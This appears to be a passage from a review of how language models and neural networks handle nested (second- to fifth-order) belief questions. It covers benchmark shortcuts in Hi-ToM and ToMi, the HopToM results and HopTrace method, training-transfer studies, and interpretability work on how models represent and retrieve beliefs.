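In Hi-ToM, 40 per cent of second-order questions have full effective order, compared with 9 per cent of third-order questions and 2.5 per cent of fourth-order questions. Adding another name to the question usually doesn't add to the reasoning required. In about half of these cases, the extra person shares an event that already settles another layer. In a third, characters see different things because they come and go, but nothing they miss affects the object. In the rest, someone's statement settles several layers at once. For 85 per cent of fourth-order questions, the right answer is either the object's real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question.

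A model does not necessarily use a shortcut that a question allows. Even when r is 1, a careful reader has to check that Ada knows Ben was watching, but the scores don't show whether a model made this check. A model could answer 64 per cent of ToMi's second-order questions correctly and still fail every question with full effective order.

First-order and second-order scores on ToMi were strongly correlated among Chan and colleagues' ten models. If the same event settles both layers of most second-order questions, the scores are correlated partly because they measure the same skill. The correlation might be lower on questions where different events settle the two layers.

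The audit also weakens the evidence that GPT-4 can match adults at high orders. Street and colleagues' statements depend on hand-written stories, so the audit used a language model to identify the supporting events. The average effective order was only 2 at the highest level. Street and colleagues had also counted mental states in separate clauses, as in the older test. Their most complicated statements have only three or four nested states, even without accounting for shortcuts.

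### Scores when every layer counts

The researchers then built a test, HopToM, by deciding who would see what before they wrote the stories. It has 100 sets of events, each told once as a story and once as a dialogue. Each version comes with one question of full effective order at each order from one to five, which makes 1,000 in all, and four comparison questions that allow a shortcut. Models had to write their own answers. These are the results on the 1,000 questions when models answered directly, without step-by-step reasoning:

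| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Average of the four models | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| People (small pilot) | 58.3% | 31.7% | 58.3% | 6.7% | 11.7% |

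The average falls by almost 30 percentage points from the first order to the second and hardly changes from the second to the third. The slight rise from the fourth to the fifth may come from how the researchers arranged the events. Each deeper layer depends on an earlier event, so the answer to a fifth-order question is one of the first places in the story. A model that tends to name early places will therefore sometimes be right by accident. The same tendency could produce correct answers in the garden story, where the answer is the drawing's first location, and in the standard second-order stories for children.

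The human figures are a poor benchmark. Twenty people recruited online in China answered questions about three of the stories and could not reread them, while the models had the full text. The participants' scores also rose from the second order to the third, probably because of the particular questions used, as there were only three at each order. Still, on fourth-order questions the participants did much better when a shortcut was available (42 per cent) than when it was not (7 per cent), much like the adults in Wilson and colleagues' first study.

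The models scored higher when they reasoned before answering. On the story versions, telling them to reason step by step raised the average across all five orders from about 40 to 55 per cent. With extended reasoning turned on, the average reached 60.5 per cent at the fourth order and 57.9 per cent at the fifth. The models can therefore answer many deeply nested questions, but they often fail when they must answer immediately.

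The answer format also affects scores. On the story questions with full effective order, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 per cent when it wrote its own answers and 89 per cent when it chose from seven options. Gemini 3 Flash gained 11 points with options, while the scores of GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly changed. The researchers point out that options can provide clues and let a model eliminate wrong answers. But the wrong options could include the object's real location and the answers to shorter versions of the question, so elimination seems unlikely to explain all of Claude's improvement, and Claude can probably work out more than its written answers show.

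### Where the wrong answers come from

To study the mistakes, the researchers used two smaller models that anyone can download, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. Most of their wrong answers to second-order questions gave the belief of the last person named. For example, when asked where Ada thinks Ben thinks the coin is, they said where Ben thinks it is. This was also the most common mistake among Dutch five-year-olds. At the fourth order, 75 per cent of Gemma's wrong answers and 50 per cent of Qwen's were the right answer to a shorter version of the question.

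Some questions of full effective order still have the same answer as a simpler question. Gemma correctly answered 64 per cent of those with two or more layers, and Qwen 56 per cent. When no simpler question had the same answer, both models scored about 10 per cent. The two groups of questions may differ in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that many of the models' right answers came from shallower reasoning.

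The researchers also blocked a model's access to one paragraph at a time while it answered, then measured how much less probable its original answer became. For correct answers, hiding the paragraph with the deciding event typically made the answer more than 100,000 times less probable, while hiding a paragraph that settled only a shallower belief made little difference. When a wrong answer matched a shallower belief, hiding the paragraph that settled that belief had the largest effect in 81 per cent of cases for Gemma and 90 per cent for Qwen. Hiding the paragraph with the right answer had almost no effect in these cases.

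This is good evidence about which event an answer came from, but weaker evidence about how the model reasoned. A model that answers "the fridge" needs the paragraph that mentions the fridge, however it reached that answer. The other paragraphs had little effect on correct answers, but that doesn't mean the models skipped the shallower beliefs. If the coin story left out the part where Ada moves the coin, a perfect reasoner would still say that Ada thinks Ben thinks the coin is in the blue tin.

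A further experiment tested a method called HopTrace, in which the language model only has to read the story and an ordinary computer program works out the answer. The model turns the story into a list of events and records, for each one, where the object was, who learned this, and who knew that others had learned it. The program then searches the list separately for the event that determines each layer, the same way the effective order is calculated. The table shows averages for the four leading models. The figures for direct answers cover both the stories and the dialogues, while the others cover only the stories.

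| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.3% | 62.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Language model with the program | 91.8% | 67.0% | 72.8% | 70.3% | 81.0% |

The program helped most at the fourth and fifth orders, where it beat the best of the other methods by 22 and 38.5 points. When the models also used extended reasoning, the averages rose to 83 and 86 per cent. Given a correct list of events, the program got all 90 questions in a sample right. This was almost guaranteed, because the program follows the same rule that determines which answers count as correct. But the perfect score means that the remaining errors on that sample came from the models' lists, not the search.

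In another version, the program moved back through the story using one character's first-order belief after another, instead of searching separately for each layer, and accuracy fell by about 40 points. In the chocolate story, the last event Ayla saw was herself moving the chocolate, which Murat also saw. A program that checks each of them in turn may wrongly conclude that Ayla thinks he will look in the toy box, because it has no record that she did not notice him. Answering the second-order question therefore requires keeping track of what each character knows about what the other saw, as well as both characters' first-order beliefs.

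### Whether the models keep their places

A model's score on HopToM's first-order questions only partly predicts its score on the second-order ones, with a correlation of about 0.58. GPT-6 Sol came first on both, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the weakest on first-order questions, came second on second-order ones, well ahead of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5.

Four models are too few to show whether first-order and second-order performance are related. If the two were unrelated, the rankings would still agree at least this closely in 9 of the 24 possible arrangements. The pattern also depends on how the models answer. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked last at the first order and first at the second, GPT-6 Sol ranked second at the first order and last at the second, and the correlation between the two orders was about −0.76. But three of the four models scored above 90 per cent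 at the first order in that condition, so differences of a few points decided most of the first-order ranking.

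## What networks learn about second-order belief from first-order training

In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, Wang and Wang (2025) trained neural networks on first-order questions alone and then tested them on second-order ones, which the training studies with children never did. Each network had the same design as a language model but started from random settings. It learned only from short stories about people moving an object between containers, each with a first-order question, so it could not have picked up second-order reasoning anywhere else.

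### Who saw whom leave

In these stories, each person moves the object just before leaving the room, and nobody comes back. For example, using the coin and tins from earlier, Ada, Ben and Dan enter a room. Ada moves the coin to the red tin and leaves, then Ben moves it to the blue tin and leaves. Cara comes in, moves it to the green tin and leaves. Dan moves it back to the red tin and leaves last.

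| Person | Last tin they used | Who they saw leave |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | Red | Nobody |
| Ben | Blue | Ada |
| Cara | Green | Nobody |
| Dan | Red | Ada, Ben and Cara |

Wang and Wang turn each story into a graph, with a point for each person and arrows from each person to everyone they saw leave. The numbers of people (n), arrows (m) and containers (q) determine how complicated the story is. This story has n = 4, m = 4 and q = 3.

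The answer to a first-order question is the last container the person used. The answer to a second-order question, "Where does X think Y thinks the coin is?", is Y's container if X saw Y leave and X's own container otherwise. So Dan thinks Ben thinks the coin is in the blue tin. Ada thinks Ben thinks it is in the red tin, because he was there when she put it in and she doesn't know he moved it.

Wang and Wang tested 12 combinations of n, m and q, with 120 graphs for each. They trained a network on 1.0 to 1.3 million first-order examples from 112 of the graphs and kept the other eight for testing, to check that it had not just memorised particular sequences of arrivals and departures. They then asked it second-order and third-order questions. A network that guessed at random among the q containers would be right 33 per cent of the time with three containers and 25 per cent with four.

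The main network, with 373 million parameters, answered nearly all the first-order questions correctly. With three containers, it got 56 to 79 per cent of the second-order questions right, or 1.68 to 2.36 times chance. Accuracy fell by 15 to 42 percentage points from first-order to second-order questions, and by another 2 to 12 points on third-order questions. A network with 1.1 billion parameters scored above 80 per cent on both second-order and third-order questions. Wang and Wang conclude that networks can generalise spontaneously from first-order to higher-order theory of mind, and that the large drop on second-order questions matches the difficulty people have with them.

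### Right answers from one name

The comparison with 1/q makes these results look better than they are. The right answer to a second-order question in these stories is always the container of one of the two people named, and the network has already learned to find both. Suppose it picks one of the two at random. Half of the time it picks the right person. When it picks the wrong one, the two containers still match one time in q, because Wang and Wang chose them at random. With three containers, its accuracy would be:

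1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3

This method scores twice chance without any nested reasoning, and the network's results fall on either side of that score. With four containers, the method scores 62.5 per cent, or 2.5 times chance, and the network scored 2.22 to 3.08 times chance.

A network that always used the first name could do better still. Four people make 12 ordered pairs, and in the example only four of these have an arrow. In the other eight, the answer is the first person's own container. Where there is an arrow, the two containers match a third of the time:

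8/12 + 4/12 × 1/3 = 7/9, or about 78 per cent

The network scored 79 per cent on stories of this size. For stories of any size, the first-name method scores 1 − a × (1 − 1/q), where a = m / [n × (n − 1)] is the share of pairs with an arrow. The table compares the network's second-order scores with those of both one-name methods for stories with three containers.

| People | Arrows | Network | First name only | Second name only |
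|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 79% | 78% | 56% |
| 5 | 7 | 70% | 77% | 57% |
| 5 | 8 | 62% | 73% | 60% |
| 6 | 7 | 66% | 84% | 49% |
| 6 | 8 | 62% | 82% | 51% |
| 6 | 9 | 56% | 80% | 53% |

In every row but the first, the network's score lies between the other two scores, as it would if the network used the first name for some questions and the second name for others. Adding a fourth container hardly changed its accuracy, which also suggests that it was choosing between two people's containers rather than among all of them.

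The scores alone can't prove that the network answered this way. One could test this by taking only the questions where the two people used different containers and scoring those with an arrow separately from those without. A network that always used one name would get every question in one group right and every question in the other wrong, but Wang and Wang report averages that combine the two groups. Always using the first name would score only about 67 per cent at the third order in the four-person stories, so the largest network's third-order results are harder to explain this way, and it may have learned something more.

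Each first-order training story includes a sentence stating where each person last moved the object, so the network can answer by finding that sentence. It never has to use the information about who else was in the room, which second-order questions depend on. Near-perfect first-order accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the network learned anything about belief.

### Whether the network resembles a child

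The large drop followed by a small one could also occur without a leap in understanding. With three containers, a network that picked at random among the people named would score 100 per cent at the first order, 67 at the second and 56 at the third, which are drops of 33 points and then 11. The actual network's accuracy fell by an average of 31 points and then 7.

Wang and Wang's stories also leave out the situation that makes the standard children's stories a good test. In the coin story, the second-order answer differs from both first-order answers once Ben has looked through the window. That cannot happen in Wang and Wang's stories because nobody returns or secretly looks in.

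It is also unclear how the network could have understood a nested question. Wang and Wang used a fixed vocabulary of names, objects and containers, and a way of encoding word positions that works better on longer text. But in the question templates they print, the word "thinks" appears only in nested questions, so training may have taught the network nothing about it. The network had learned to connect a name in the question with a sentence about that person, and two names would give it two such sentences. In training, the only name came after "What does" and shortly before the object. In a nested question, the first name comes after "What does" and the second comes shortly before the object, so either could determine the answer.

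Children have an advantage over networks given only first-order training, because by the time they hear a second-order story, they have heard many nested sentences, including some about what people say or want. A fairer experiment would train a network on nested sentences unrelated to belief, along with first-order belief questions, before testing it on second-order questions.

### Training language models on selected orders

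Language models can already process nested sentences, but their training text probably includes second-order stories too. If extra training on first-order questions improves a model's second-order answers, that training may only have brought out an ability the model already had.

Several researchers have used reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, to train models on some orders of Hi-ToM questions and then tested them on others. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) describes training a model with half a billion parameters on questions up to the third order. Its score on fourth-order questions, which were not in its training, rose from 24 to 86 per cent.

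Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a likely reason. Their own trained model did better on Hi-ToM's third- and fourth-order questions (above 95 per cent) than on its first- and second-order ones (89.5 per cent), and its written reasoning made little sense. Checking by hand, they noticed that the answer is usually where the object was when the first person named left the scene. This rule gets 95 per cent of all questions right, and 99 per cent at the third and fourth orders. It is close to the first-name method in Wang and Wang's stories. A model that learned it from third-order questions would do just as well at the fourth order, without considering any of the other people.

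This could also explain why the model in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* got better at fourth-order questions but worse at the simplest ones after training only on third-order questions. Training on a mixture of lower and higher orders avoided much of the conflict. Adding fourth-order examples to the mixture made little difference, apparently because the model could already answer them using patterns from the lower orders.

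Zhong and colleagues then tested whether such training carries over to different stories. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on ExploreToM, which also allows shortcuts. Its accuracy on new ExploreToM questions rose from 62 to about 95 per cent, but its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 44 to about 35 per cent. The model had not learned a general skill at following beliefs.

Results were better on test sets in which no shortcuts were found. Models trained on first-order questions did better at higher orders if the training rewarded them for reasoning in writing before answering than if it taught them to give the right answer directly. The method also affected second-order scores when training covered both orders. On OpenToM, a set of stories with questions about attitudes as well as locations, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 95 per cent at the first order with either method.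 At the second order, it scored 88 per cent with written reasoning and 77 per cent without.

Some evidence suggests that language models can transfer what they learn from first-order questions to second-order ones, though this seems to depend on the training method. These models had already learned from a huge amount of text, which makes the results much weaker evidence that first-order training can create second-order ability.

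### Finding beliefs inside a model

Another approach is to look for the same internal mechanism behind both orders of belief reasoning. Each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word in the text. Researchers can read these activations, change them and see whether the model's answer changes.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) is an early test of whether a language model's activations encode what a character believes. In one of its stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor may or may not see the swap. The researchers gave Mistral-7B the story and then a statement about what the pitcher contains. They trained simple classifiers to tell from the activations whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

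They could read the truth from many parts of the model, with up to 98 per cent accuracy. Noor's belief was harder to read. Accuracy was no better than chance in most parts, but reached about 78 per cent in a few parts of the middle layers. Shifting the activations towards "Noor believes this, but it is false" raised the model's accuracy on false-belief questions from 33 to 66 per cent. Random shifts made almost no difference, so the model evidently uses this information when it answers. The same shift lowered accuracy on true-belief questions from 95 to 85 per cent, so it partly made the model more inclined to attribute false beliefs.

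Applying the shift on ToMi raised the model's false-belief score from 64 to 71 per cent. ToMi includes second-order questions, but Zhu and colleagues do not report first-order and second-order results separately. Their method also shows that a belief is present in the model, but not how the model computes it.

### How a model looks back for a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the process step by step. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers "beer" as follows:

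1. **Numbering.** In layers 20 to 34, the model marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are all "first".
2. **Linking.** In layers 33 to 38, it stores the marks for Bob and the bottle at the word "beer", next to the mark for the beer itself.
3. **Finding the right drink.** When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model copies their marks to the last word of the prompt. They match the marks stored at "beer", so the model retrieves "first drink".
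4. **Finding the word.** Between layers 52 and 56, it uses "first drink" to look back at the story and retrieve the word "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 "lookbacks". To test step 4, they used one story whose right answer was "coffee", the second drink, and another whose right answer was "tea", the first drink. They copied the activations at the last word of the tea prompt into the coffee prompt. When they copied them after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", the first drink in the coffee story. At that stage, the activations must have carried the drink's position rather than its name.

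A third lookback deals with who can see what. If the story says that Bob can observe Carla, the model marks that sentence and later uses the mark to retrieve what Carla did. It can then answer "coffee" when asked what Bob believes the cup contains. Without that sentence, the right answer is "unknown". Prakash and colleagues think the mark leads the model to Carla's number, but they could not confirm this.

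They found the same steps in two other models, and preliminary evidence of them in the kind of false-belief story that Zhu and colleagues used. But the activations that carried the information were in different directions in the two sets of stories. A model may therefore use the same method for two sets of questions without using exactly the same circuit, even when both sets are first-order.

All the questions in this study were first-order. To answer the second-order question in the chocolate story, a model would also have to record that Murat saw Ayla and that Ayla did not see him watching, which might take one visibility lookback inside another. Even on first-order questions, none of the three models consistently answered correctly when the story had a third person, container and drink and said who could see whom.

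### Whether second-order questions use the same parts

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for shared parts more directly. They gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that one set of activations, which they call the "slot", holds a colour and another, the "router", selects whether the answer should be Anna's belief or the truth.

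The two parts were tested by copying each from one prompt to another. Copying the slot from a prompt about a red cup changed the answer from "blue" to "red". This worked almost as well for questions about the truth as for questions about belief, so the slot is not specific to beliefs. Copying the router switched the answer between Anna's belief and the truth without bringing over a colour from the other prompt. The results held in models of about seven billion parameters from three families.

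In a preliminary experiment, Steele and colleagues found that second-order questions use the same slot as first-order ones but a different router. If this is right, a model that has learned first-order questions already has part of what it needs for second-order questions but must still learn to select the right belief. That would be consistent with partial transfer between the orders.

But the second-order prompts make this hard to judge. In the example given, Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model has to complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". The right answer, "blue", is also what Ben really thinks, so a model can answer correctly without using any information about Anna. It would then naturally use the same slot as for a first-order question about Ben.

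*Beyond Belief Nesting* describes a related experiment with third-order questions. In two models, information about each person named in the question went straight from that person's name to the end of the prompt, with very little passing through the other names. This suggests that the models do not build the chain of beliefs one name at a time, although they may combine the beliefs at the end.

A clearer test would use stories in which the second-order answer differs from both people's own beliefs, as in the coin story after Ben looks in. Researchers could train a small network on first-order questions alone, find its slot and router, and check which of the two it uses when it answers these stories correctly.
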